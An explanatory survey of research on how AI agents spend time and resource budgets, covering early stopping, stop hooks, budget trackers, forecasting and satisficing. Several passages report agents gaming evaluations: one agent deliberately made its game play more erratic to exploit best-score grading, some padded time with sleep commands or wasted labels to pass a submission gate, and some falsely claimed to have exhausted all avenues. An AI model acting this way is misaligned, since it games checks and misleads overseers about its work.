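- Most combinations of model and task had only three recorded runs, so a replay sometimes ran out of runs with time to spare. This makes the gains from restarting somewhat too low.
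- The replays don't charge for grading or for setting up a new run.
- They keep the best graded version. If the harness had returned the last attempt instead, restarting would have lost about 8 points compared with a single run. An agent whose work nobody grades along the way may not know which attempt to keep.

Replay also cannot show what would have happened if the harness had told the original agent to continue, because the harness never did so in any recorded run.

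### Rankings per hour worked

A model's score at the deadline depends on both how well it works and how long it works before stopping. Zheng and colleagues separated the two by measuring each model's gain on AutoLab after the first 5% of the budget. They divided this gain by the time the model was given, and separately by the time it spent working. Both figures in the table are in points per full task budget.

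| Model | Runs the agent ended | Median budget used | Gain per budget given (rank) | Gain per budget worked (rank) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 53% | 95% | 51.9 (1) | 64.7 (5) |
| GLM-5.2 | 38% | 100% | 51.2 (2) | 59.9 (6) |
| Kimi K2.7 | 63% | 68% | 49.1 (3) | 71.5 (4) |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 72% | 64% | 46.4 (4) | 78.6 (3) |
| LongCat-2.0 | 51% | 99% | 43.5 (5) | 59.6 (7) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 87% | 21% | 41.6 (6) | 122.8 (1) |
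| GPT-5.5 | 97% | 21% | 32.3 (7) | 118.6 (2) |

Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5 rank last in progress per hour if all the time they were given is counted, but first if only the time they worked is. This reversal is partly an artifact of stopping early, which raises a model's hourly average because the first hour of a task usually brings more progress than the fifth. When Zheng and colleagues compared all the models between 5% and 20% of the budget, while most runs were still going, Gemini still ranked first, but GPT-5.5 dropped to third.

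Runs that end early also distort curves of score over time. The average rate of gain is the share of runs still working multiplied by the average rate among those runs. Between an early and a late stretch of the AutoLab budget, the share still working fell from 0.81 to 0.44, and their rate fell from 98.3 to 20.5 points per budget. On a logarithmic scale, runs that had ended account for 28% of the slowdown, so the curve partly reflects when the models stopped and is not purely a measure of what they can do.

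### Harnesses that refuse a stop

Some harnesses use a *stop hook*, software that sends the agent back to work when it tries to finish. ByteDance's *EdgeBench* (2026) uses one on 134 tasks in science, software, mathematics and other fields, and gives agents at least 12 hours for each. The harness also resumes runs after crashes. Claude Opus 4.8 averaged 39.0 points after two hours, 48.1 after six and 51.3 after twelve. GPT-5.5 averaged 36.8, 44.5 and 48.4 at the same times. On the 51 tasks with published curves, Zheng and colleagues calculate that, for each of five models, between 31% and 43% of the gain made after the second hour came in the last six hours.

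In one *EdgeBench* run, GPT-5.5 had to reconstruct a published analysis of a gravitational wave from detector data. It made 224 submissions over 12 hours. Only 27 of them noticeably raised its best score, but that score still rose from 42.8 to 67.0. In the final hours, one part of the analysis improved from about 47 points to 95. An agent that stopped after an ordinary submission, as GPT-5.5 usually did on AutoLab, would have missed most of these gains.

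*Infrathon* (Hu, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) used a stop hook with newer models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5. In its 25 tasks, agents had 12 or 24 hours to make the software that trains and runs AI models more efficient. In 135 of 150 runs, the agent improved its best result in the second half of the time budget. In 51 runs, a new best came after at least a quarter of the budget had passed without one. In three runs that Hu and colleagues selected, the agent declared the work complete, and the hook then led to further gains of 7%, 14% and 25%.

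Those three runs show that a completion claim can be badly wrong, but not how often this happens. Gains in the second half were usually small. The median was about 3% among runs that already had a positive score at halfway, and only 33 of the 150 runs gained more than 10%. A 3% gain may well justify another 12 hours for a program that thousands of machines will run, but it may not for most other work.

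Running an agent for longer also gives it more chances to get lucky or exploit the grader. While building *EdgeBench*, its developers found that an agent had deliberately made its play in a game task more variable, because only its best result counted. Across 311 submissions, its best score was 1,501 and its average was 484. The developers revised or dropped the tasks where they found such tricks. Even so, a best score that rises with time is weaker evidence of better work when the score is noisy.

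These harnesses also help with the question that replay left open, whether one long run is better than several short ones. *EdgeBench* gave Claude Opus 4.8 the same 12 hours in two forms on 17 tasks. One continuous run averaged 43.0 points, while the best of six separate two-hour runs averaged 36.1. Hu and colleagues found that the answer depends on the task. Taking the best of four short runs worked slightly better than one long run for improving a single computation, but reached only 77% of the long run's result for improving a complete system. Improvements to a large system build on one another, and a fresh start discards them. (In both studies the clock cut the short runs off, so they are not quite the same as runs that an agent chose to end.)

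A very simple harness can keep an agent from stopping early. Brilliantov, Hernández-Cano and Abbé (2026, *How Much of a Harness Does a Strong Agent Need*) tested one that gives an agent a few basic tools and a short prompt to continue whenever it ends a turn. On machine learning competitions with a 24-hour budget, this harness matched or beat four much more complex ones with every leading model they tried.

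An instruction given in advance can work too, although agents don't always follow it. *CompressionBench* (Zhong, Li and colleagues, 2026) asked six agents to shrink language models to fit a storage limit and told them to work until an eight-hour deadline, with no further prompts. In 17 of the 36 runs, the agent declared the task complete but later changed the compressed model. Kimi K3.1 Pro did this in five of its six runs, Claude Opus 5.5 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash in four each, and Claude Sonnet 5.5 in none.

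When an agent declares that it is finished, that is therefore poor evidence that it has run out of things to try. But continuing afterwards doesn't guarantee a better result. Claude Sonnet 5.5 never returned to a model it had declared finished, yet it produced the best compressed models on average by the benchmark's main measure.

### Agents that continue after a correct fix

Researchers have found the opposite pattern on tasks that an agent either passes or fails. *Termination Lag* (Cim, Topcu and Kandemir, 2026) studied agents that repair reported bugs in real software, where hidden tests decide whether each repair is correct. Cim and colleagues saved the code after every step and later ran the hidden tests on it to find when the agent had first solved the problem.

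In the main experiments, with two openly available models, 35% to 60% of the steps in a typical successful run came after the first correct version. The newer GPT-6 Luna (36%) and Claude Haiku 5.5 (54%) fell within the same range. Agents spent about half or more of these extra steps on checks, such as running tests, and most of the rest on reading files. In 1 to 8% of the runs that reached a correct version, the agent later broke it and submitted a wrong one.

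In hindsight, the work agents did after a correct repair was useless, but they could not see the hidden tests and so could not be sure the repair was correct. The open model Qwen3-Coder solved 44% of one set of 500 tasks. Its first edit was correct in 82% of the runs that ever reached a correct version, but in only about 36% of all runs. Always stopping after the first edit would have lowered its success rate by about 8 percentage points, while continuing after a correct repair lowered it by less than half a point.

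In the stopping model, headroom on a pass-or-fail task is either the full score or zero, and the agent doesn't know which. Another check can therefore be worth the time even if the repair turns out to have been correct. On an open-ended task, such as making a program faster, a check can confirm that the current version works but can't rule out a better one. The agent still has to decide whether to keep looking after the current version has passed every test.

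Both patterns could therefore come from the same habit of building something that works, checking it carefully and submitting it as finished. An agent with this habit will often keep checking a bug repair long after the solution is correct, but it can finish an optimization task with most of the budget unused. Neither Zheng and colleagues nor Cim and colleagues tested this explanation directly. A test would need to give the same agents two versions of a programming problem, one that asks only for a working program and one that also rewards speed.

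## Do agents know how much budget they have?

Suppose an agent has worked for three hours on a four-hour task and has an idea that would take 20 minutes to build and check. To use the remaining time well, it must know that an hour is left, estimate that the idea needs 20 minutes, and start on it. It may instead believe that only ten minutes remain, expect the idea to take 90 minutes, or get both figures right and submit anyway. Each of these mistakes leaves an hour unused, but giving the agent a clock would correct only the first.

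The agents that quit early in the AutoLab runs rarely checked the clock, so they may not have known how much time they had. But experiments that test each ability separately suggest that newer agents can usually work out how much time has passed. They are poor at forecasting what their work will need, and they differ widely in how they respond to a limit.

### Reading the clock

A language model has no internal clock and can only infer the time from text, such as the timestamps in a log. *AgentTime* (Ofengenden and Andriushchenko, 2026) tested how well this works by asking three agents how long their own finished runs on 23 tasks had taken. With the full record of the session, GPT-5.6 Sol's estimates were typically off by a factor of 1.07. Without timestamps and other time cues, the factor rose to 5.38 for Sol and reached about 2.6 for GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1.

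Much of the error came from short exam questions. On the other tasks, the agents' estimates without time cues were off by a factor of 1.4 to 2.0. Agents with a tool that reported elapsed time gave almost exact answers. An agent can therefore know how much time it has used if the harness gives it access to timing information and the agent checks it.

### What a visible balance changes

Other budgets may leave no such evidence. An agent with an allowance of web searches has to count its own calls unless the harness displays the total. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Budget-Aware Tool Use Enables Effective Agent Scaling*, studied this with agents that answer difficult questions by searching the web and opening pages. Each agent had an equal allowance of searches and page visits. These are the averages per question for Gemini 2.5 Pro on BrowseComp, a set of questions that require persistent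 searching:

| Agent | Allowance of each call | Searches | Pages opened | Correct answers | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 10 | 7.87 | 0.60 | 10.3% | 5.2 cents |
| Standard | 30 | 13.77 | 1.33 | 10.5% | 8.0 cents |
| Standard | 100 | 14.24 | 1.36 | 12.6% | 9.9 cents |
| With Budget Tracker | 10 | 8.48 | 1.09 | 12.8% | 6.8 cents |

The standard agent made about 14 of its 100 allowed searches. It stopped because it concluded that it had found the answer or was stuck, even though its context was not full.

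Budget Tracker is a small addition to the harness that shows the agent, after every tool response, how many calls it has used and how many remain. With ten calls to each tool, an agent with the tracker opened nearly twice as many pages as one without it. It also matched the accuracy of an agent without the tracker that had 100 calls to each tool, at about two-thirds of the cost. When both agents had 100 calls to each tool, the tracker raised accuracy from 12.6% to 14.6%. Across three models and three sets of questions, it added 1.0 to 2.6 percentage points, and some of these gains were no larger than the variation between repeated runs.

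The tracker also includes advice on how to spend at different budget levels, and each update includes an instruction to make the best use of the agent's resources. Some of the gain may come from these instructions rather than from the visible balance.

Liu and colleagues then built a fuller system, BATS (Budget-Aware Test-time Scaling). It keeps a checklist of things to look for and adjusts its plan to the remaining budget. When the agent proposes an answer, a verification step checks it against each clue in the question and decides whether to accept it, keep investigating or try another approach. Even after accepting an answer, BATS starts new attempts until the budget runs out, and a model then picks the best answer.

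With 100 calls of each kind, the full system reached 24.6% on BrowseComp, nearly twice the standard agent's 12.6%. Results for partial versions show where the 12 points came from:

- Showing the balance added 2.0 points.
- Planning and verification added another 4.1.
- Continuing after the first verified answer added 5.9.

About half of the improvement therefore came from a harness that kept working when the agent would have finished, as the stop hooks in the previous section do. The visible balance alone contributed a sixth. (Gemini 2.5 Pro dates from 2025, and newer models may respond more strongly to the same information.)

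### Stopping because the context seems full

A model may stop early because it underestimates its remaining budget. The best-documented case involves the *context window*, the amount of text a model can process at once. According to Fortune (2025), the AI company Cognition found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 sometimes cut corners or left tasks unfinished when it estimated that it was running out of space, even with ample room left. Its estimates of its remaining tokens were precise but consistently too low.

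Anthropic saw the same behavior, known as *context anxiety*, while developing harnesses for long programming jobs. Summarizing the earlier conversation so that the same agent could continue with a shorter history did not solve the problem for Sonnet 4.5. Anthropic solved it by clearing the context window and having a new agent continue from written notes on the state of the work, but these resets made the harness more complex and each run slower. The behavior was largely gone in Claude Opus 4.5, and Anthropic removed the resets.

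A wrong estimate of how much budget a task needs can have the same effect as a wrong figure for how much is left. *Lost in Context*, a paper from the 2026 ICML machine learning conference, attributes context anxiety partly to models' inability to estimate how many tokens a task will take. Some reasoning models gave up on problems they could solve. The paper also reports that models can learn other strategies for long problems and stop showing the behavior.

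### Forecasting what the work will need

In *BAGEN*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested models' forecasts of the resources they still needed in four settings: box-pushing puzzles, multi-step information searches, repairs of real software bugs, and warehouse management with limits on money, time and space. They first recorded complete runs by five models without enforcing a budget. They then replayed each run to the model that had produced it and asked at every turn how much more it would need to finish. The model could give a range or say the task was impossible.

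A range scores well if it is narrow and contains the true figure. If the run needed R more units, a range from L to H that contains R scores 1 − (H − L)/R, with a minimum of zero. A range that misses R scores zero. Suppose a run needs another 1,000 tokens. A range of 900 to 1,200 scores 0.7, while 1,100 to 1,200 scores zero because it misses the true figure, and 0 to 2,000 scores zero because it is too wide.

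On the software repairs, the models' forecasts did not follow their ability to do the work:

| Model | Bugs repaired | Ranges that contained the true need | Average score of the ranges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 71.9% | 30.3% | 0.160 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 68.8% | 22.3% | 0.130 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 68.8% | 23.2% | 0.112 |
| GPT-5.2 Instant | 57.8% | 44.3% | 0.115 |
| Qwen3 235B | 33.3% | 6.5% | 0.021 |

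GPT-5.2 Instant's ranges contained the amount actually needed most often, but they scored lower than Opus's, so they must have been wide. Across all settings, task success and budget awareness had a correlation of only about 0.35.

In all 20 combinations of model and setting, models underestimated how much more budget they needed more often than they overestimated it. In runs that failed, they still called the task feasible more than 70% of the time after using 60% of the budget. Most warnings came in the last fifth of the run, when little of the budget could still be saved.

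Even these late warnings could save tokens. Lin and colleagues calculated that ending each run at its first "impossible" would have saved 28 to 64% of the tokens in failed runs, depending on the model. It would also have lowered success rates by 1.6 to 4.2 percentage points, because some of the stopped runs would have succeeded.

Training helped more with recognizing impossible tasks than with estimating how much budget a task needs. On the box-pushing puzzles, it raised a small model's accuracy at predicting success or failure from 25.5% to about 90%. Much of this gain probably came from learning the answer format, since guessing between two outcomes should be right about half the time. After further training, the model's estimated ranges still contained the amount actually needed in only 47% of cases. Training on one type of task also carried over poorly to others.

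Over-optimism of this kind explains overspending better than it explains unused budgets. An agent that always expects to need a little more will keep spending its budget on a task it cannot finish. The forecasts are also about the budget needed to reach a goal. Lin and colleagues did not ask their models how much an existing result would improve with more work, which an agent needs to know when deciding whether to stop an optimization task.

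Newer agents, by contrast, tend to overestimate how long they will take when they forecast in minutes. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko asked three of them how long each of 222 tasks would take, then timed separate runs without a limit. The forecasts were too high for 83% of tasks with GPT-5.6 Sol, 66% with GPT-6 Astra and 63% with Claude Fable 5.1. The median forecast was 15 minutes for all three, but the median run took 6 minutes for Sol, 10 for Astra and 13 for Fable.

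The timing of the question doesn't explain the difference, since Lin and colleagues also found underestimates in a pilot that asked for forecasts at the start. The studies also used different models, tasks and units. A model could underestimate tokens and overestimate time if it writes faster than its forecasts imply. For example, it might forecast 3,000 tokens at 10 per second, which would take five minutes. If it then writes 6,000 tokens at 60 per second, it has underestimated the tokens by half but finishes in 100 seconds. Neither study tested this explanation.

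Overestimating how long work will take could make an agent stop too soon. An agent that expects its next change to take 15 minutes won't start it with 10 minutes left, even if the change would take only 6. But this can only explain unused time about as long as the next piece of work, and many agents leave hours unused.

### Pacing work to a stated limit

Cole and colleagues tested whether agents work differently when they have less time. They ran six models on all 26 OWE-Bench engineering tasks under shorter and shorter limits, down to 1/128 of the original, or roughly 2 to 8 minutes per task. Only the limit and the time stated in the instructions changed. The table shows how much of the limit the agents used at the longest and shortest settings, and their average scores at three limits.

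| Model | Time used at 1/128 of the limit | Time used at the full limit | Score at 1/16 | Score at 1/4 | Score at the full limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 88% | 86% | 14.3 | 34.1 | 54.6 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 106% | 95% | 21.1 | 32.3 | 44.2 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 60% | 75% | 9.5 | 21.4 | 41.6 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 106% | 95% | 17.7 | 32.1 | 41.2 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 92% | 56% | 4.1 | 8.7 | 12.4 |
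| GLM-5.3 | 103% | 74% | 3.3 | 6.4 | 11.8 |

(Use can exceed 100% because the harness checks the limit only between turns.)

The two GPT models worked up to nearly every limit. Claude Fable 5.2 used 82 to 88% of the time allowed, and Claude Opus 5.5 used 60 to 75%. An agent that didn't know its limit could hardly use such a steady share of it across limits that varied 128-fold. An agent that stopped when it finished the work would use most of a short limit and much less of a long one, and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash comes closer to that pattern.

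Using more of the time did not always bring a better result. Fable 5.2 scored highest at the full limit with 14% of its time unused. GPT-6 Astra led it by 5 to 7 points at every limit up to an eighth of the original, but the Claude models gained more from long limits. Raising the limit from half to full added 11.1 points for Fable 5.2 and 10.0 for Opus, compared with 5.6 for Astra and 4.0 for Sol. Elapsed time is also only a rough measure of how much work an agent did. At the longer limits, the Claude agents spent about half of their time waiting for commands to finish, while the GPT agents more often ran commands in the background and kept working.

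A controlled test on one task shows that a time limit can affect an agent's score even if the agent never reaches it. Cole and colleagues had Opus 5.5 design an electric aircraft, with a limit of either four or eight hours. Runs with the eight-hour limit scored 14.3 points higher on average (95% confidence interval 8.2 to 20.7), even though 38 of the 48 finished within four hours. Runs with the four-hour limit stopped after a median of 1.1 hours.

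The shorter limit did not cut off any runs, so running out of time cannot explain the lower scores. Opus had not reached the best design it could make when it stopped at 1.1 hours, since the same model with the same tools made better ones under the longer limit. The ten runs that lasted more than four hours are unlikely to account for the whole difference. If the other 38 had gained nothing, those ten would have had to score about 69 points higher on a 100-point scale than the four-hour runs.

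How Opus planned its work seems to explain this. Each run included 12 test flights in a simulator, and Opus always used all of them. It typically submitted its design 15 to 20 minutes after the last flight, often with hours left. In one run, it wrote, "I have about three hours left but no flight tests remaining." Opus used its twelfth flight after a median of 79 minutes under the eight-hour limit and 51 minutes under the four-hour limit, so it had less time for design work between flights under the shorter limit.

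This complicates the rule from the first section that a resource with slack has a shadow price of zero. In an ordinary optimization problem, raising an unreached limit changes nothing. Here the agent also uses the stated limit to plan, so raising it can improve the result even though the agent never used up the original hours.

Doubling the limit again, to 16 hours, raised Opus's score by another 10.8 points, though the confidence interval was wide (2.1 to 19.3). Opus worked for 8.9 hours on average instead of 2.5, and continued for a median of 2.6 hours after its last flight. On a storm-surge forecasting task, doubling the usual four-hour limit raised Opus's score by 7.1 points. GLM-5.3, by contrast, worked for about 1.6 hours on the aircraft task and earned almost the same score whether the limit was 8 or 16 hours.

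Cole and colleagues read the records of Opus's runs on four other tasks to see why it stopped. Opus looked up its deadline in the first or second step and stopped when it estimated that too little time remained for another change and a complete check. In one run with about 23 minutes left, it wrote that "there's not enough time for another change plus a full validation run." Halving the time limit reduced this safety margin of unused time only to 60 to 67% of its former length, as one would expect if part of it covers a final check that takes equally long under either limit.

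Opus evidently tracks its deadline, so a more visible clock would probably not make it use much more of its time. It might leave less time unused if it could better predict how long it will take to make and check a change.

### One long run or two short ones

If agents leave time unused or slow down towards the end of a run, dividing the time between two attempts might work better. Cole and colleagues tested this in an experiment of 1,440 runs on five tasks, using Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol. They compared one full-length run with two half-length runs, keeping the result from each short pair that scored better on the practice cases available to the agent.

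The single long run scored 5.7 points higher than the run chosen from two half-length runs. One half-length run scored 9.7 points lower than the long run, and choosing between two recovered 4.0 of those points. Choosing by the hidden scores would still have left the short runs 3.4 points behind. The long run's advantage was 13 points in training a language model and 7 to 8 in designing buildings and aircraft. The two methods tied on the other two tasks, arranging the functions of a program and filling cloud gaps in satellite images.

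The two short runs together used about as many hours as the long one, so less total work does not explain the loss. This result is consistent with the gains from restarting agents that quit early, because a restart uses time the first agent left unused, while this test shortened the limit before either agent began.

### Asking an agent to use all of its time

A limit sets only the maximum time an agent may work, but Ofengenden and Andriushchenko asked agents to work for a full set period, such as 20 minutes or several hours. Each agent attempted each of the 222 tasks for three different lengths of time, the longest usually 16 times the shortest.

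| Agent | Runs within 5% of the requested time | Typical factor by which runs missed it | Increase in working time when asked for 16 times as long |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 63% | 1.18 | 12.1 times |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 39% | 1.77 | 5.0 times |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 4% | 2.86 | 1.9 times |

Fable 5.1 mostly took as long as the task needed, regardless of how long it was asked to work. It stopped early on 89% of the longest requests, after a median of 30% of the requested time. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko swapped Fable's and Astra's harnesses on a subset of tasks, and most of the difference between the models remained, so the model mattered more than the harness.

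On open-ended work, Fable 5.1's run time depended much more on the time requested. When asked to work on one optimization problem for 10, 40 and 150 minutes, it ran for 3.6, 12 and 61 minutes. It used between 30 and 41% of the requested time, much like the steady share its successor used on OWE-Bench.

An agent can also fill the time without doing anything useful. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko read the records of 49 Astra runs that ended on time, all on tasks more complex than answering a question. In 11 of them, Astra was still improving its result or running a necessary job near the end. In 24 it was rechecking earlier work, and in 14 it appeared to have finished and then used a sleep command to wait until the time was up.

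On nearly two-thirds of tasks, the score was the same at the longest requested working time as at the shortest, and it rose on only about a quarter. Many of the tasks were questions with a single right answer, so extra time was of little use once the agent had found it. In other cases, stopping early lowered the score. On one computer-use task, Fable scored 36% when asked to work for 15 minutes and 100% when asked to work for an hour.

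### Buying more when there is more to spend

Experimenters can test this more precisely with money, because they can set prices that make one particular purchase necessary. *EcoAgent-Bench* (Wu, Gong and colleagues, 2026) gave agents a price list and a budget for answering questions. A local search cost 18 units, reading a document 22, a broader web search 70, and a deep research tool 260.

For 115 of the questions, the local documents lacked a necessary source that only the deep research tool could find. A complete solution required about 322 units. Wu and colleagues gave GPT-5.4 budgets of 202, 370 and 644 units, and only the two larger budgets were enough. The model used deep research on none of the questions at 202 units, on one at 370, and on three at 644. In most attempts, it made no tool calls.

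They also varied the budget on 72 questions that a cheap search could answer. As the budget rose from 90 to 240 to 480 units, Gemini 2.5 Pro's average spending rose from 116 to 191 to 248, which means it exceeded the smallest budget on average. Gemini responded to the largest budget by buying deep research more often, on 19.4% of the questions compared with 1.4% at the two lower budgets, although none of the questions required it.

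Wu and colleagues distinguish staying within a budget from using the budget to decide what to do. An agent needs to judge both whether it has enough evidence and whether it has enough budget left for the next action. Showing it the remaining budget helps only with the second judgment. Each model had one attempt per question at each budget, and all are older than the models in the OWE-Bench tests, so these results may not describe current agents.

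In the main evaluation of 304 tasks, GPT-5.4 spent an average of 97 units per task, the least of the three models that worked from this price list. But it succeeded on only 3.9% of tasks, so it spent about 2,500 units per success. Claude Sonnet spent more than twice as much per task but succeeded on 24.0%, or about 860 units per success.

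## Do models settle for a good enough result?

An agent that knows its budget and has enough left for another attempt may still stop because its current result seems good enough. This is called satisficing, and it could explain almost any early stop after the fact. It is a useful explanation only if it leads to testable predictions that differ from those for an agent that stops because further improvement isn't worth the extra work.

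### Simon's aspiration level

The idea comes from the economist and cognitive scientist Herbert Simon, who proposed in *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955) that people often simplify a decision by sorting outcomes into satisfactory and unsatisfactory ones instead of ranking them all. The boundary between the two is the *aspiration level*. Simon's example is someone selling a house who regards $15,000 as an acceptable price, anything above it as very satisfactory and anything below as unsatisfactory.

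Simon argued that a rational seller who prefers $25,000 to $16,000 may still accept $16,000, because offers often arrive one at a time. The seller has to accept or refuse each offer before seeing the next, so a seller who accepts $16,000 never gets to compare it with $25,000.

The aspiration level also changes with experience, rising when satisfactory options are easy to find and falling when they are hard to find. A seller who gets three offers above $15,000 in the first week will start to expect more, and one who gets none for months will settle for less.

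In 1956, Simon named this behavior "satisficing" and applied it to a simple animal that needs only food and can see only a short distance ahead. The animal can survive by exploring until it sees food and then going to it, without working out the best route. A searcher following this rule doesn't need to know how good the options can get, how likely each one is or how much effort further search would take.

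### Two rules that stop at different points

A *resource-rational* searcher does use this information. It stops when the expected gain from more search no longer justifies the time and computation required. The stopping model from the first section is one version of this rule.

Suppose that each attempt at a task is equally likely to get any score from 0 to 100, and that the final result is the best score minus 2 points for each attempt. If the best score so far is b, another attempt has a (100 − b)/100 chance of beating it, and when it does, the average improvement is (100 − b)/2 points. The expected gain is therefore (100 − b)²/200, which equals the 2-point deduction when b is 80. A resource-rational searcher continues until it has at least 80, while a satisficer with an aspiration level of 60 stops once it has at least 60.

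Suppose the first four attempts would score 45, 62, 71 and 85:

| Attempt | Best score so far | Expected gain from another attempt | Satisficer (level 60) | Resource-rational searcher (cost 2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45 | 15.1 | continues | continues |
| 2 | 62 | 7.2 | stops | continues |
| 3 | 71 | 4.2 | | continues |
| 4 | 85 | 1.1 | | stops |

After deductions for each attempt, the satisficer ends with 58 points and the resource-rational searcher with 77. But satisficing doesn't always mean searching less. If each attempt took 18 points off the score, the resource-rational searcher would stop at 45, while the satisficer would try again. And a satisficer whose level was 80 would behave exactly like the resource-rational searcher in the table. Experimenters can't tell from a single stop which rule an agent follows, so they have to change the conditions and see how the agent responds.

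### What each rule predicts

One such change is a larger budget. If each attempt reaches the searcher's stopping point with probability p, and the budget allows n attempts, the searcher makes (1 − (1 − p)ⁿ)/p attempts on average. In the example, p is 0.4 for the satisficer and 0.2 for the resource-rational searcher. The table gives each searcher's average number of attempts, and that number as a share of the budget.

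| Attempts allowed | Satisficer (level 60) | Resource-rational, cost 2 | Resource-rational, free attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.6 (80%) | 1.8 (90%) | 2 (100%) |
| 5 | 2.3 (46%) | 3.4 (67%) | 5 (100%) |
| 20 | 2.5 (12%) | 4.9 (25%) | 20 (100%) |

When each attempt carries a penalty, both searchers make slightly more attempts as the budget grows but use a smaller share of it. A falling share is therefore weak evidence for satisficing. The two rules differ more when attempts carry no penalty. The resource-rational searcher then uses the whole budget, because another attempt might improve the result and can't worsen it, while the satisficer still stops at 60.

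Another test is to tell the searcher that better results exist. Suppose it holds a score of 62 and wrongly believes that scores only go up to 70. Another attempt then seems worth less than half a point, so a resource-rational searcher stops. If it learns that scores go up to 100, the expected gain rises to 7.2 points and it continues. A satisficer with a fixed threshold ignores the news, but one whose threshold moves with experience may raise it and continue too. Continuing is therefore evidence against a fixed threshold, but it doesn't show whether the searcher raised its threshold or corrected its belief about the range of scores.

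### Learning a hidden judge's taste

Fulcrum Research's *Inverse Rubric Optimization* describes a task that allows these comparisons. An agent has to discover what kind of poem a judge scores highly. The judge is a language model with a hidden scoring guide, or rubric, based on the style of a poet such as Milton. The agent writes guidelines, a separate model follows them to write poems on a range of topics, and the judge scores the poems. Each score uses one *label* from the agent's budget.

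The agent chooses how many poems to have scored at a time, and can revise its guidelines as often as it likes until the labels run out. It then submits its final guidelines, which the researchers test on new topics. On their scale, 0 is roughly the score of poems written without guidance and 1 the score of poems whose writer can see the rubric. If those two scores were 3 and 9, an agent whose guidelines led to poems averaging 6 would get 0.5. A score above 1 is possible, because seeing the rubric doesn't guarantee the best possible poem.

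The models improved when they had more labels, but by default they didn't use all of them. As the budget grew, they used more labels but a much smaller share of the total. This looks like satisficing, because only the quality of the final guidelines counts towards the score, and saving labels doesn't raise it.

Although the labels were free, the agent still had to read the poems and work out why the judge preferred some of them, which used tokens and filled its context. A resource-rational agent could stop because another round of analysis didn't seem worth the tokens and context.

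The rising number of labels is also only loosely consistent with a fixed threshold. In the example above, the satisficer's number of attempts hardly changes once the budget is large enough to reach 60 reliably. An agent with more labels might instead aim higher or use larger batches to measure more precisely. Halving the random error in an average score takes four times as many labels, so precision alone could use many of them.

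Claude Fable 5 came closest to the plateau that a fixed threshold would produce. It did better than every other model with few labels, but it didn't improve at the largest budget and ended near the level of the older Claude Opus 4.6. A limit on what the model could work out about the judge would also produce this plateau.

### What the agent believes is reachable

In a follow-up that same month, the researchers separated two ways a run can fall short. An agent's *efficiency* is how much it gains per label, and its *propensity* is how many of the available labels it chooses to use. Most experiments used Claude Opus 4.6 as the agent, with five hidden judges and budgets of 100, 1,000 or 10,000 labels.

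One change was a short message telling the agent that some set of guidelines would score close to perfect, for example around 9 on the judge's scale, and that a score of around 4 was far from the best it could learn to do. The message contained no information about the judge's taste. With 1,000 labels, adding the message raised GPT-5.5's normalized score from 0.133 to 0.412.

A fixed threshold can't explain this result, because the agent learned from the message only that better results existed. Either the agent raised its threshold, or it corrected a low estimate of what was possible. The message could also have helped the agent decide how much to change. An agent whose guidelines score 4 will adjust the details if it thinks the maximum is 5, but if it knows 9 is possible, it can infer that it has missed something major about the judge's taste.

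The results for label use are harder to reconcile with either rule. For Claude, the researchers mostly combined this message with general advice to test different hypotheses, compare good and bad examples and keep improving. The combined prompt raised scores without increasing the number of labels used. With 10,000 labels available, agents that received it used fewer labels than the others but about 1.3 times as many tokens, and they ended with higher scores.

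Both searchers in the numerical example would have responded by making more attempts. The agents instead thought more about each attempt, so simple satisficing explains their behavior only if "search" includes looking for explanations as well as better scores. One guess is that the agents had been accepting the first plausible theory of what the judge liked, and the prompt made them more demanding. But the advice in the prompt could have had the same effect by itself.

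The researchers also tried a long instruction that told the agent to really try and explained what trying means, without mentioning the task. It had no positive effect, although they note that a better version might. If the agents had been unwilling to make an effort, this instruction should have helped at least as much as the statement about achievable scores did.

### Four ways to keep an agent going

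The researchers also changed the harness to make agents continue after they submitted their guidelines or as their context grew:

- A "work harder" loop saved every submission and told the agent to look for improvements.
- A submission gate told the agent that the final test would unlock only after it had used 95% of its labels.
- A handoff replaced the agent with a fresh one whenever it submitted. The new agent received the saved guidelines, a summary from its predecessor and all the earlier scores.
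- Compaction shortened the agent's history every 40,000 tokens and kept only the most recent part in full.

With 10,000 labels, handoff and compaction led to the highest scores. The gate made agents use nearly all their labels, but they used many of them badly. Late in the run, they had the judge score very large batches of poems from guidelines they had already tested, apparently just to reach 95%. The gate would look successful if only unused labels were measured.

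The "work harder" loop failed in a different way. In 13 of its 15 runs, the agent claimed it had reached a plateau or run out of ideas. It kept answering the harness but stopped using labels, with more than half of the budget left on average. One agent wrote that it had "exhausted all productive avenues of optimization" after using 3,400 of its 10,000 labels. Another declared its guidelines optimal when their average score was 4.1, although the message in the other experiments described a score of around 4 as far from the best.

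These agents reported that nothing better was available, not that their results were good enough. That is a resource-rational reason to stop if it's true. Simon's account can also explain why they stopped, because a searcher who keeps failing should lower its aspiration level until the best result so far meets it. The two accounts are hard to tell apart here, since a model can describe a lowered standard as a proven limit.

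Neither account explains why a fresh agent helped. The new agent inherited the scores and files, so it had roughly the same information as its predecessor, yet it found further improvements. (The restarts on long engineering tasks described earlier were different, because those agents started without the previous agent's work.) Something about the long record of previous attempts seems to have made the old agents less productive or more likely to stop.

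A test with 1,000 labels suggests that fresh agents also think more. Single agents with this budget usually used nearly all of it, so early stopping was rarely a problem. The researchers then split the budget among five agents in a row, telling each that it had only 200 labels. Scores rose, and the agents used about 2.4 times as many tokens for about the same number of labels. With a budget of 100, replacing the agent after every 10 labels worked better than after every 20, and both worked better than never replacing it.

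Together, the prompt and the handoff roughly doubled the score at every budget. But all of these experiments come from one research group, cover a narrow set of poetry tasks, and mostly use one model as the agent. The researchers call the experiments an existence proof that such changes can have a large effect. The effects may be smaller on tasks where the agent can calculate how far it is from the best result, or in newer models that use more of their budget without being prompted.

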